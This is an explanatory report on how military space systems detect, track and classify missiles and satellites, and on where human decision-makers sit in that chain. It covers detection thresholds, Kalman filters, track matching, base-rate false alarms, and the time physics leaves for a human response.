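# Autonomous threat detection and tracking in military space operations, and the human role in it

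## What is detected and tracked from space, and where people decide

Armed forces use satellites and ground-based radars and telescopes to find and follow possible threats: missiles in flight, other countries' satellites, and vehicles, ships and aircraft. Software does much of this work. It separates signals that come from real objects from background noise (detection) and joins successive detections into a track, a running estimate of one object's position and motion. People still make most judgements about an object's purpose and how to respond, though software now helps with some of them. The public record is fullest for the United States, whose Space Force, a separate military service since 2019, operates the country's missile-warning satellites.

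### Three missions

Missile warning means detecting a launch and telling commanders what was launched, from where and towards what. The United States launched the first of its Defense Support Program satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, in 1970, according to *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). Their successor is the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Missile tracking, which is harder, means following the missile through the rest of its flight closely enough to aim an interceptor at it. Dahlgren (2023), in *Getting on Track*, calls this standard "fire control-quality" and distinguishes it from looser tracking, which can show roughly where a missile is heading but isn't accurate enough to guide an interceptor to it. Golden Dome, the American missile-defence programme ordered in January 2025, needs fire control-quality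 tracking.

The second mission is watching other satellites. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Doctrine Publication 3-100, Space Domain Awareness* (2023) lists about 8,400 working satellites in orbit in July 2023 and some 44,900 other tracked objects, many of them debris. The service used to call this work "space situational awareness", which meant finding, tracking and identifying these objects. Its current term, "space domain awareness", also covers what each object can do and what its operator intends. Intent is the difficult part, because a satellite that can approach another to inspect or repair it can also grab or damage it, and it may do a harmless civilian job for years before anyone uses it as a weapon. A telescope can measure such a satellite's position, but a person or a program has to infer its purpose.

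The third mission is finding military objects on the Earth's surface, and for moving targets it is the least mature. American forces used to do this with large radars on aircraft. Defense News' *Space Force preps infrastructure operators for target tracking mission* (2025) reported that the Defense Department wants satellites to replace at least part of what one of those aircraft, the retired E-8C JSTARS, provided. The Space Force is working on this with the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. That agency has launched more than 100 satellites into low orbits in recent years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Zeroes in on Targeting from Orbit, but Timeline Unclear*, but satellites built specifically to track ground targets are not due to start launching until 2028. Breaking Defense (2025) updated a story after the Space Force clarified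 that satellites launching before then could "enable" the tracking of ground targets but were not designed for it. Tracking aircraft from orbit comes next, under a $4.16 billion agreement with SpaceX that the service announced in Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program*.

### Two orbits

A satellite in geostationary orbit, 35,786 km above the equator, circles the Earth once a day and so stays over the same point on the ground. It has a constant view of a large part of the globe, and a handful of such satellites can cover nearly all of it. SBIRS satellites in this orbit carry two infrared sensors, one that scans the Earth continuously and a more sensitive one that stares at chosen regions. Sensors on other satellites, in highly elliptical orbits, cover the poles.

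One drawback of geostationary orbit is its distance from Earth. From that height, a sensor can detect the large, hot plume of a missile in its boost phase, the first minutes of flight while the engines burn. Once the engines stop, the missile is far dimmer, and Dahlgren writes that today's geostationary warning sensors cannot track it in detail from then on. The satellites are also few, expensive and predictable in position, which makes them attractive targets.

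Low Earth orbit extends up to about 2,000 km. A satellite at 1,000 km is roughly 36 times closer to the ground beneath it than a geostationary one, and since brightness falls with the square of distance, the same heat source directly below appears about 1,300 times brighter. But the lower satellite has any one stretch of ground in view for only about ten minutes, according to GAO, and its speed makes it harder to separate a target from the changing background. Continuous coverage therefore requires many satellites. In one of Dahlgren's simulations, 91 satellites at 1,000 km covered the globe without gaps if each could look across an angle of 120 degrees, but left gaps at 110. The Space Development Agency, which is building the American low-orbit network, estimates that its first three operational batches will need 616 satellites, including those that relay data, and each satellite lasts about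 five years. To follow a missile for longer than one satellite's pass, software must also hand the track to the next satellite.

### One launch, step by step

The six steps from sensor to response are to detect, track, identify, judge the threat, decide and act. They fit together in a real attack on the night of 7 January 2020, when Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American and coalition troops. *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (Air Force Times, 2021) draws on interviews with the Colorado squadron that was operating SBIRS. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) is the best public source on the procedure for such an attack. It examines a redacted 2011 instruction on missile warning from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces.

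A person or a computer must first judge whether a hot spot is a missile. Aurora, solar glare and interference can resemble a launch. SBIRS satellites process the signal on board and transmit events that the software flags. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Based Infrared System* fact sheet, they also send down the raw data so that computers on the ground can process the same scene again. Under the 2011 instruction, either the sensor system or an operator may generate and release a notification. Strategic Command concedes there that the balance between catching launches and sending out anomalous reports can be adjusted, but that no setting eliminates anomalous reports.

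The next step is tracking, in which software determines whether a series of detections belongs to one object moving in a particular way. An infrared image gives a missile's direction from the satellite but not its distance, so two satellites must view the missile at the same moment from different angles to establish its height, position and heading.

The crew then identifies the missile. SBIRS is sensitive enough for operators to tell which class of missile they are looking at. The 2011 instruction counts a wrong class as a separate reporting error, because "correct typing" triggers particular actions further up the chain. Operators have done this job with help from displays and databases, and the Space Force's custom-built AI applications now include tools that help missile-warning operators identify tracked threats (Edwards, 2026, *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making*).

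Strategic Command counts a missile as a threat if it could endanger North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, American forces, national security interests or allies. Software can compute where a missile will land, but under the instruction people judge whether it is a threat, and they divide the task. The Missile Warning Center in Colorado works out whether a report from a theatre (a regional zone of operations) is real or false. The head of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, assesses whether North America is under attack, and regional commanders do the same for forces in their own areas. In January 2020 the crew had been expecting an attack since the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani four days earlier, and had arranged the staring sensors to cover the region. The mission commander recalled that they "knew immediately"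 it was the threat they had been waiting for. They were right, and expecting an attack made them faster, but it could also make a crew quicker to see an attack that isn't there.

How sure they must be before passing on a warning is a policy choice. For attacks within a region, commanders have adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning, which puts speed first and accepts more false reports. For a possible nuclear attack on the United States, the report must be unambiguous, and the system is built to confirm a launch with two kinds of sensor, infrared and radar.

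That night, people decided to send the warning and, at the bases, to take cover. The squadron telephoned two command centres, and a largely automated network carried the message on to the bases. A security team at Al Asad air base heard "incoming" over the radio, ran back to its armoured vehicle and closed the door as the first missile struck about 100 metres away. Nobody died, although 110 people needed treatment for traumatic brain injuries. The warning helped prevent deaths, as did an earlier intelligence report that had led commanders to evacuate part of the force. According to a Space Force general, the missiles were in the air for six minutes, so detection, warning and taking cover all had to happen within that time. At a base with missile defences, the last step may instead be to fire an interceptor.

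### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe three degrees of human control. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person can intervene in time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) applies these terms to weapons, based on who selects and engages the target, but they can describe any action a machine takes.

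These labels fit whole systems badly. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers an alternative that engineers still use. It distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. In missile warning, as the 2011 instruction and the SBIRS crew describe it, the degree of human control differs at almost every stage.

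| Action | What a person can do about it | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite flags a heat source and sends the event to the ground | Nothing until it arrives | Out of the loop |
| Ground crew releases a missile report | An operator must take two separate actions to send it; in a crisis the site commander may reduce this to one | In the loop |
| Network distributes the report | Cancel a false report, or shut down distribution if the system keeps producing them | On the loop |
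| Troops shelter, or a battery fires | Depends on the commander, and on the mode in which the battery is running | Any of the three |

So saying that a system "has a human in the loop" means little without specifying which action the human approves. DiNapoli (2026) goes further in *The End of the Loop*, arguing that the idea suited simpler, linear systems and is no longer useful. That seems too strong for a single action, such as releasing a report, where the three degrees are still clear enough, but it is a fair criticism when applied to a chain of actions.

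A person reviewing 1,000 objects in orbit may have formal authority over every alert but time to think about very few of them. In Defense One's *As space becomes more crowded, Space Force turns to AI*, Space Force official Seth Whitworth asked how much trust it would take to have one person reviewing 10, 20 or 1,000 objects, and said he did not know the number.

### Decisions that fire nothing

A warning satellite carries no weapon, so it falls outside the American definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. But the judgements made before firing, called targeting-adjacent decisions, strongly influence whether force is used and against what. They include calling an object hostile and ranking a list of threats.

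Such a decision determines what the operator sees. Dahlgren's team simulated the infrared view of a hypersonic weapon (one that flies very fast and manoeuvres within the atmosphere) from 1,000 km up. In the plain image the weapon was too dim to pick out by eye, even at the centre of the frame. It appeared only after a program had combined several frames and computed the motion of the pixels. An operator cannot check such a result by looking at the original image, and if the program discards the object, the operator has no reason to look for it. The low-orbit network will move more of this work onto the satellites. GAO describes a planned processor on each tracking satellite that detects possible missiles, forms two-dimensional tracks and writes them into a standard message before anything reaches the ground.

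The way staff report a threat also determines how certain it looks. Staff at the Missile Warning Center give commanders in the region a "worst case" along with anything they know to be false. This is sensible for getting people into bunkers, but it reflects the staff's choice about how to treat doubt, and the same report may look quite different to an officer who is considering striking back. Threats to satellites can be even less certain. In February 2022 a solar storm thickened the upper atmosphere and brought down 38 of 49 newly launched Starlink satellites. When a military satellite fails, someone has to judge whether the cause was a storm, a fault or an enemy, and the Space Force's doctrine acknowledges that the answer will influence the response.

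The point at which a person enters the process also determines how much time they have to decide. Spending a minute confirming a launch would have left the troops in Iraq with five minutes instead of six. A missile aimed at a satellite in low orbit also flies for only a short time, and may come from the ground, a ship or an aircraft, so the Space Force expects commanders to make some of these decisions quickly and with limited information. Someone who receives a finished label with a minute left can accept or reject it but can do little to test it.

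### What is public and what is secret

Orbits, satellite numbers, budgets, doctrine, the broad design of the processing and some accounts by the people who run the systems are public, but performance mostly is not. The Space Force refused to give the time between detection and warning in January 2020, and one of its generals, Deanna Burt, said that disclosing exact timelines or limitations would help the enemy. The squadron leader would say only that his crew took less than half the time the rules allow, and did not give the limit. One of the few public timings appears in a 2011 photograph caption, Air Combat Command's *Demonstration of a mock missile detection sequence*. A radar crew in California had 60 seconds from first detection to send its analysis to the Missile Warning Center. Senior American officials have also not confirmed whether the country has developed lethal autonomous weapons,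 according to the Congressional Research Service.

This leaves many official claims impossible to check. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), a Space Force profile of a missile-warning officer, credits her with helping to cut processing times by more than 38 percent during an Iranian attack in October 2024, and with "a 74 percent reduction across 150 missile defense engagements". Ayre gives no baseline for the first figure and does not say what fell by 74 percent. The crew may well have become much faster, but the article does not give enough information to confirm it, and it gives none on how often the reports were right.

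The 2011 instruction is more informative, but Strategic Command may have replaced it since, and censors blacked out the ten measures the command uses to grade its theatre warnings. Hayes also found no current public figures for how many events the system detects and dismisses each day. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate how often the current warning system raises a false alarm, or whether new software has raised or lowered that rate.

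## How software detects an object, tracks it and judges it a threat

Software can estimate an object's position and speed well because physics limits how things move. Working out what the object is and whether it is a threat is much harder. Because real threats are rare, even an accurate classifier will be wrong in most of its alarms. The false alarm rates of today's warning systems are mostly secret, but the reasons for false alarms are not, because the methods come from public textbooks and papers, and anyone can follow the main calculations by hand.

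### Finding a signal in noise

An infrared sensor is a grid of pixels that each measure brightness repeatedly. The readings fluctuate even when no object is in view, because of the electronics and the random arrival of light. The usual measure of this fluctuation is the standard deviation, or sigma. The simplest detector sets a threshold some number of sigmas above the average and counts any reading over it as a detection.

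Software that checks every pixel of a million-pixel sensor once a second runs 86.4 billion tests a day. If the noise follows a bell curve, it exceeds a threshold of five sigma above the average about once in 3.5 million tests, which produces about 25,000 false detections a day. Raising the threshold to six sigma cuts this to about 85, but the software then misses more faint targets. The last column of the table is for a target whose true brightness is 5.5 sigma above the background.

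| Threshold | False crossings a day | Chance of detecting the target in one frame |
|---|---|---|
| 4 sigma | 2.7 million | 93% |
| 5 sigma | 25,000 | 69% |
| 6 sigma | 85 | 31% |

Designers usually set the detection threshold according to how many false alarms they can tolerate, an approach known as the Neyman–Pearson criterion. A sensor with more pixels needs a higher threshold, because the limit applies to the total number of false alarms from all pixels. *False Alarm Rate based Statistical Detection Limit for Astronomical Photon Detectors* (2024) explains this for telescopes. A threshold of about 4.2 sigma limits a single pixel to one false alarm a day, while limiting a million pixels to a total of one a day takes about 6.7 sigma.

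A large missile is much easier to detect than an aircraft because it is far brighter. In a model in *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026), the plume of an intercontinental missile, seen from geostationary orbit, is about 780,000 times stronger than the sensor's noise. The heat of an SR-71, a very fast reconnaissance aircraft, is 7.8 times stronger. The model still gives a 99.89% chance of detecting the aircraft, with a false-alarm probability of one in a million per test. But a million-pixel sensor that tests each pixel once a second would produce, on average, one false alarm every second.

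Comparing several frames helps a great deal, because random noise rarely crosses the threshold twice in the same place. The software could lower its threshold to four sigma but ignore a crossing unless another follows in each of the next two frames, in the same pixel or one of its eight neighbours. Each first crossing could then continue in 9 × 9 = 81 ways, but noise would produce a full chain only once every four or five days. The 5.5-sigma target would pass all three tests 81% of the time, compared with 69% for a single five-sigma test.

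Designers can also allow for a missed detection. In *Advanced Electro-optical Space-Based Systems for Missile Surveillance*, Lawrie and Lomheim (2001) simulated a warning satellite that reports a missile after detecting it in three of four looks. Each look had a 95% chance of detecting the missile, which gave the satellite about a 99% chance of reporting it.

Software can't reliably detect the faintest targets in a single frame, because any threshold low enough to catch them also lets in too much noise. "Track-before-detect" methods add up the brightness along possible paths through many frames and apply the threshold only to the total. With nine possible moves per frame, more than 10^19 paths lead to each pixel after 20 frames. Dynamic programming makes the search feasible by keeping only the best path to each pixel and extending it one frame at a time.

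Bampton, Ma and Do (2025), in *A Unified Analysis for Dynamic Programming Track-Before-Detect Algorithms*, prove that the chance of error falls exponentially as the number of frames grows. However, their guarantee excludes a zone around the target that widens with every frame, so more data makes it more certain that something is there but less certain exactly where it is. The proof also assumes that extreme noise readings are at least as rare as on a bell curve.

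### When the background is not random

Sunlit clouds violate that assumption. Warning sensors can use wavelengths that the atmosphere absorbs, which hides most of the ground, but sunlight reflected from high clouds still reaches them. Subtracting the average brightness of the scene removes the smooth parts and leaves the cloud edges.

Lawrie and Lomheim measured the effect in a simulated scene of high cloud, using a threshold of 6 kilowatts per steradian (a unit of brightness in a given direction). About 1 reading in 10,000 exceeded the threshold when each pixel covered 1.8 km, and 1 in 10 did when each covered 3.6 km. The sensor's own noise was about 1 kilowatt per steradian, so the threshold was roughly six sigma, and random noise would cross it about once in a billion readings. Even with the finer pixels, the cloud made false crossings about 100,000 times more common. Finer pixels also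 need more detectors and a larger telescope, which make the satellite heavier and more expensive.

Requiring several frames does little here, because a cloud edge is still there two seconds later. If the crossings were independent, requiring three in a row would reduce the chance of a false detection from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a trillion. But if a pixel that has crossed once has a 90% chance of crossing again, the three-frame rule removes only about a fifth of the false detections. Sunlight on high cloud is the usual explanation for the false Soviet warning of 1983. The problem persists. *A Review of False Alarm Suppression Technology for Infrared Early Warning Satellite* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2020), five of whose six authors are at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy, states that false alarms seriously reduce the effectiveness of such satellites.

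Engineers therefore look for some other difference between missiles and clutter, their word for unwanted background detail. A plume and a cloud differ in colour, meaning how their brightness is spread across wavelengths, and *Two-color infrared missile warning sensors* describes a search for the pair of infrared bands that separates them best. Missiles and clutter also differ in how they behave over time. For sensors on ships, Kim and Lee reject clouds by their spatial features and glints of sun on the sea by their inconsistency from frame to frame. They found the glints hardest to remove. A second satellite also helps, because it views the same cloud at a different angle to the sun. Lawrie and Lomheim counted how often two satellites would both report the missile.

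Each of these methods assumes something about the background and fails when that assumption is wrong. For instance, filters that pick out small bright spots often also sharpen cloud edges. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 1,000 papers on the problem and concludes that no algorithm yet handles all the main difficulties at once.

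### Keeping a track

A track begins when software links a few detections that one moving object could have produced. The radar in *Space Surveillance with High-Frequency Radar* (2025) needs only two detections. The standard tool for updating the track is the Kalman filter, which predicts where the object will be and corrects the prediction with the next measurement.

Consider an object moving along a line. A second ago the estimate put it at 93 km, moving at 7 km per second, so the filter predicts 100 km. The earlier position and speed were not exact, and the model leaves out some small forces, so the prediction has a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2 km). A sensor now measures 103 km, with a variance of 1. The filter computes how much weight to give the measurement, called the gain, from the two variances:

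gain = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

The new estimate lies 0.8 of the way from the prediction to the measurement, and its variance is smaller than either of the other two:

estimate = 100 + 0.8 × (103 − 100) = 102.4 km

variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

A real filter does the same with six numbers, three for position and three for velocity, and uses matrices in place of the single variances.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the variances. If the filter had given its prediction a variance of 0.25 instead of 4, the gain would have been 0.2 and the estimate 100.6 km. A filter that gives its prediction too small a variance gives very little weight to measurements showing that the object is not where it was predicted to be.

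Before using a measurement, the software applies a test called a gate to check whether the measurement plausibly belongs to the track. The gap between measurement and prediction, called the innovation, is 3 km here, and its expected variance is 4 + 1 = 5. Squaring the gap and dividing by the variance gives a score of 9/5 = 1.8. A correct match would score above 6.6 only 1% of the time, so this measurement passes. A measurement of 107 km would score 49/5 = 9.8. A correct match scores that high only about once in 570 tries, so the software would reject the measurement.

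A measurement may fail the gate because it is noise or belongs to another object, because the variances are wrong, or because the object has fired its engine. Later measurements usually make the cause clear. They return to the predicted path after a stray reading, but after a manoeuvre they keep missing it, often by a growing distance.

### Detecting a manoeuvre

Manoeuvre detection is a more careful version of the gate. As long as the model of an object's motion is right, the innovations are random. A run of large ones is evidence that the model no longer fits, and *A Survey of Manoeuvring Target Tracking Methods* (2015) describes formal tests for this.

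The designer again has to decide what chance of a false alarm to accept. Han, Choi and Kong (2026), in *Reference-Filter-Driven Transition Probabilities for IMM-Based Satellite Maneuver Detection*, simulated four satellites in low orbit measuring the direction to a geostationary satellite once a minute. They allowed their monitoring filter a 5% chance of a false alarm over 371 readings, or about 1 in 7,400 per reading.

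Small engine burns take time to detect. The simulation used an angular error of 0.0011 degrees per reading, which amounts to about 700 to 800 metres at that distance. A burn that changes the target's speed by 1 metre per second shifts it by only 60 metres in the first minute, and takes about twelve minutes to shift it by as much as that error. The method detected such a burn along the direction of travel in 80% of runs, after a median of 107 minutes. It detected a burn ten times larger in every run, typically within 4 minutes.

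Han and colleagues also identify a flaw in some adaptive trackers. A common design runs two filters, one for an object that is coasting and one for an object that may be manoeuvring, and blends their estimates according to how well each predicts. The blend also depends on how often the object is likely to start a manoeuvre. Outsiders do not know this rate for a foreign satellite, so some versions adjust it using the filters' output. But after a burn, blending pulls the coasting filter towards the other one, so the coasting filter's errors stay small and the evidence of the burn weakens. Han and colleagues avoid this by taking the evidence from a third filter outside the blend.

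Estimates of when a satellite made a burn improve with more observations, so a commander can get a rough answer early or wait for a firmer one. The method in *Improved Uncooperative Spacecraft Maneuver Detection with Space-based Optical Observations* (2025) uses observations from after a burn to work out when it could have happened. For the European satellite Sentinel-3A, the range of possible times narrowed as more observations came in. Telescopes on the ground can reveal velocity changes of a few centimetres per second in geostationary orbit, according to Han and colleagues, but hours or days may pass between sets of observations.

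### Matching many detections to many tracks

With many objects in view, the software must also work out which detection belongs to which track. It applies the gates first because they are quick, then does a slower, more accurate calculation on the detections that pass, as *Hypothesis Management in Situation-Specific Network Construction* (2013) explains. Matching is difficult when a detection falls inside two gates.

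Suppose the software predicts two objects at 100 km and 104 km, and the sensor reports detections at 103 km and 108 km. Matching the closest pair first assigns the 103 km detection to the second object, a miss of 1 km, and leaves the 108 km detection for the first, a miss of 8 km. Swapping the detections gives misses of 3 km and 4 km, which is much more likely because the squared misses add up to 25 instead of 65. Global nearest neighbour matching chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total.

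*Autonomous Angles-Only Multitarget Tracking for Spacecraft Swarms* (Kruger and D'Amico, 2020) compares this with the main alternatives. Global nearest neighbour is simple but can perform badly when objects are close together. Joint probabilistic data association updates each track with a weighted mixture of the detections that might belong to it, but generally assumes the number of objects is known. Multiple hypothesis tracking keeps several possible sets of matches between detections and tracks until later frames show which was right.

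The program soon has too many possibilities to keep them all. Ten objects and ten detections can be paired one to one in 3.6 million ways in a single frame, and the total multiplies with each new frame, so the program has to keep deleting the unlikely ones. The algorithm in *Scaling Data Association for Hypothesis-Oriented MHT* (2019) can handle hundreds or thousands of hypotheses in real time, but it may still delete the correct one.

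A wrong match can cause further errors, because the filter corrects one object's track with another object's position. That makes the next prediction less accurate and the next match more likely to be wrong. Kruger and D'Amico warn that when a spacecraft navigates by camera angles alone, a single wrong assignment can make the estimate diverge. Two satellites that pass close together could also swap identities, and the operator would see two normal-looking tracks with the wrong labels.

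Known satellites cause another kind of error. Some methods treat unwanted detections as random noise spread evenly across the view. But a catalogued satellite keeps reappearing in a predictable place, so these methods can mistake it for a new object, as *Information-Driven Search and Track of Novel Space Objects* (2024) points out. As with sunlit clouds, a persistent detection probably comes from something real, but that may not be the object the software is looking for.

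### From a track to a type

At these distances, telescopes rarely show an object's shape. With the telescope in *Topological Sweep for Multi-Target Detection of Geostationary Space Objects* (2020), one pixel spans 780 metres at geostationary distance, far more than the width of a typical satellite. The satellite appears as a dim smudge a few pixels across, among stars that a 30-second exposure stretches into streaks about 100 pixels long. Software therefore has to classify objects by how their signals change.

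For a missile, the main clue is how its infrared brightness changes over time. The short-range missile that Lawrie and Lomheim modelled grew brighter as it climbed through the atmosphere, peaked, and then faded as its exhaust burned less with the surrounding air. Burn time, the shape of the brightness curve and the acceleration along the track help to distinguish classes of missile.

A light curve is a record of how much sunlight an object in orbit reflects over time. A tumbling rocket body flashes at regular intervals, while the brightness of a satellite that holds a steady orientation changes smoothly as the angle of the sun changes. A break in the pattern may mean that the satellite has turned, deployed something or lost control. But many combinations of shape, surface and rotation can produce the same curve, so a light curve can rule out some explanations without proving any one of them.

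Radar sends out its own signal and measures an object's distance directly from the delay of the echo. The shift in the echo's frequency gives the object's speed towards or away from the radar, and the echo's strength depends on the object's size, shape, material and orientation. A radar whose signal spans 1 gigahertz can separate parts of an object that lie about 15 cm apart along the line of sight, which is enough to estimate a satellite's length and pick out some of its structure.

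The oldest way to turn these measurements into a label is to write rules, such as a minimum speed or a range of altitudes for a missile. Engineers can inspect and test such rules, but real objects often fall close to the limits. A neural network learns the boundary between classes from labelled examples, adjusting thousands or millions of internal weights until its outputs match the labels. It can use combinations of features that no engineer would have written down. Deep-learning methods, which use neural networks with many layers, account for about 64% of the methods Bouwmans and colleagues reviewed.

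Neural networks need many labelled examples, but hostile launches are rare. Bouwmans and colleagues note that the field has no single large, realistic dataset covering the range of real conditions, and Kruger and D'Amico point out that training images that represent space well are difficult to generate. A new weapon may look like nothing in the training data, but a network can still label it confidently because an ordinary classifier has to choose among the classes it was trained on.

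### Why decoys are harder than noise

Once a missile's engines have burned out, it may release a warhead along with decoys, such as light balloons. Detecting these objects may be fairly easy, but telling which one is the warhead, a task called discrimination, may be difficult. Above the atmosphere there is almost no air to slow the lighter objects, so a balloon and a warhead that start together at the same speed follow nearly the same path. Even perfect tracking with a Kalman filter therefore can't distinguish them by their motion. Air drag separates them as they re-enter, but that leaves little time to intercept the warhead.

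The remaining clues are temperature, brightness, rotation and radar echo, and an opponent can try to make the decoys match the warhead on each. It can also put the warhead inside a balloon so that the warhead looks like a decoy.

Telling a warhead from a decoy differs from detection because an opponent can remove the differences the software relies on. Suppose a warhead is 2 degrees warmer than a decoy, and one reading has an error of 10 degrees. A single reading is almost worthless, but averaging 100 independent readings cuts the error to 1 degree, and the difference begins to show. If the opponent removes the difference by putting a small heater in the decoy, averaging more readings won't help. Unlike noise, an opponent can also learn which features the software uses and redesign the decoy.

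### When real threats are rare

Suppose 1 track in 10,000 is hostile, and a classifier flags as hostile 99% of hostile tracks and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million tracks, 100 are hostile, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless tracks. Of the 10,098 flagged tracks, only 99, or about 1%, are hostile.

Statisticians call the share of real threats the base rate, and ignoring it is a common mistake. This classifier would have to cut its false-positive rate to about 1 in 10,000, a hundredfold improvement, for half the tracks it flags to be real threats. Alternatively, if a second sensor were just as accurate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, about half the tracks that both flagged would be hostile. The second sensor would add nothing if the same cloud caused both to raise a false alarm.

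A neural network's confidence score can mislead in the same way. Training sets often contain similar numbers of hostile and non-hostile examples, because a network learns little from a few hostile ones among thousands. If a network trained on equal numbers gives a track a score of 99%, the track has a 99% chance of being hostile when half of all tracks are hostile. If only 1 in 10,000 is hostile, the same evidence supports a probability of about 1%.

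The base rate also changes with events. If a crisis raises the share of hostile tracks to 1 in 100, half of the tracks that the same classifier flags as hostile will be hostile. This partly justifies how the SBIRS crew read the signals in January 2020, in light of an attack they expected. But nobody can measure the base rate of an event that has happened once or never, so the rate for a large nuclear attack has to be estimated by judgement.

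The Space Force tracks more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). Operators therefore have over 200 potential events to deal with each day. Sodders doesn't say how many of these tracks operators dismiss, so the figures don't show how many false warnings reach commanders.

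The project Sodders describes uses machine learning to assess dozens of features, including motion, speed and altitude. In a trial on more than 100,000 recorded tracks, it removed 80% of the false ones and, according to the Space Force, no real ones. If it performed as well in service, about 240 false tracks would remain for each real one. Operators would have far fewer tracks to check, but almost all of them would still be false. The claim that no real tracks were removed is also hard to assess without knowing how many the trial included. If the trial had 1,200 false tracks for each real one, it included only about 83 real tracks, and a system with a true miss rate of more than 3% could still miss none of them.

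Sodders says the aim is to reduce the number of false events that operators see. But John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, the company developing the software, told C4ISRNET that the system would mark a track as doubtful and still show it to the operator, who would decide. The operator could then overrule the software, which would not be possible if it removed the track, but would have just as many tracks to look at. Stengel also said that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so satellites with better sensors may increase the need for this kind of filtering.

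Errors also build up along the chain. *Space sensemaking and space domain understanding*, a Space Review article promoting the tracking company ExoAnalytic, gives the example of four automated steps that each work 99% of the time and together succeed 96% of the time. If each step works 90% of the time, the total drops to 65.6%. These figures assume that the steps fail independently, and the 99% rate that ExoAnalytic claims to reach is self-reported.

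### Motion and intent

ExoAnalytic's four steps convert image positions into sky coordinates, match the measurements to known objects, update the orbits and detect manoeuvres. All four concern motion, which physics can predict. Six numbers describing a coasting satellite's orbit largely determine where it will be in an hour, and each new measurement shows whether the prediction was right. Software can use these comparisons to find its own errors and learn from them.

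No law of motion links a satellite's orbit to its owner's intent, and that intent may never become known. If one satellite approaches another and then leaves, a data analyst would not know whether to label the example an inspection or a rehearsal for an attack. The owner can also change plans without moving the satellite.

Even a perfectly measured manoeuvre may be weak evidence of hostility. Geostationary satellites make small burns every week or two to hold their positions, and the burns of 1 to 3 metres per second in the simulation by Han and colleagues include these routine ones. Suppose an analyst thinks a hostile satellite would make a certain approach 90% of the time, and a harmless inspection satellite 60% of the time. Seeing the approach multiplies the odds of hostility by only 1.5, raising them from 1 in 1,000, for example, to about 1.5 in 1,000. Tracking the approach to the nearest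 metre would not change these estimates, which come from the analyst's beliefs about the satellite's owner.

General James Dickinson, then head of US Space Command, wanted "insight into the intent of those potential adversaries" (quoted in the Space Review article). *Decision Support Systems for Critical Space Infrastructure Assets* (Brown, Ciesielski and Chand, 2023) proposes software that would combine radio, optical and other signatures with intelligence data to estimate the probability of a threat. This could help analysts notice connections and apply the same standard to every case. But the estimate would depend on a starting probability and assumptions about how enemies behave, and people would have to supply or approve both.

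Brown and colleagues open with an example of a threat that was detected but misjudged. Two days before a Chinese surveillance balloon entered American airspace in January 2023, the US government reported that it was on its way, but nobody flagged the report as urgent.

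## How much time physics leaves for a human decision

A common argument for letting machines decide in space is that events there move too fast for people. Anyone can use public figures to check this for most threats, because the time available is roughly the distance divided by the speed, minus the time sensors need to detect the threat. The answers range from hours, when one satellite slowly approaches another, to no time for some missiles in their boost phase. These calculations give the most time a person could have, but they don't show how long commanders take to agree.

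### Signal delay

*Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, a June 2026 article in The Space Review, applies the argument to an American warning satellite in geostationary orbit. In its scenario, another craft closes in, the satellite has "mere seconds" to dodge, and a "massive light-time delay" prevents operators on the ground from helping in time.

Radio signals travel at about 300,000 km per second, so they take 0.12 seconds to cover the 35,786 km to geostationary orbit, or 0.14 seconds from a ground station at the edge of the satellite's view. Sending a picture down and a command back up takes about a quarter of a second, during which a craft closing at 10 metres per second moves less than 3 metres. For a satellite 1,000 km overhead, the round trip takes less than a hundredth of a second.

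The article makes a stronger case about two other delays. An operator has to see the threat, work out the geometry and get approval from superiors, which can easily take minutes. A commander can shorten this procedural delay by giving the authority to someone on duty. An enemy can also jam the link, which shuts the operator out for as long as the jamming lasts. Jamming differs from signal delay, although the article describes it as signal delay stretching to infinity, because engineers can make a link harder to jam or provide a second route but cannot speed up light.

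Satellites in low orbit also have gaps in contact. At 500 km, a satellite circles the Earth in about 95 minutes and stays above the horizon of any one ground station for less than 12 minutes, even on a pass directly overhead. With a single station, its operator would be out of touch for more than 80 minutes of every orbit. More stations or relay satellites can fill the gap. A geostationary satellite has no such gaps because it never leaves its station's view.

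### Attacks on satellites

The time available depends mainly on how the attacker travels. The speeds and distances below are illustrative.

| Attack | Assumption | Time to arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Slow approach by another satellite | 100 km at 10 m/s | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Faster approach | 100 km at 100 m/s | 17 minutes |
| Satellite on a crossing orbit | 1,000 km at 10 km/s | 100 seconds |
| Ground-launched missile, target at 500 km | Just enough speed to get there | About 6 minutes |
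| Faster missile, same target | Average of 4 km/s | About 2 minutes |
| Ground-launched missile, geostationary target | Just enough speed to get there | About 4 hours |

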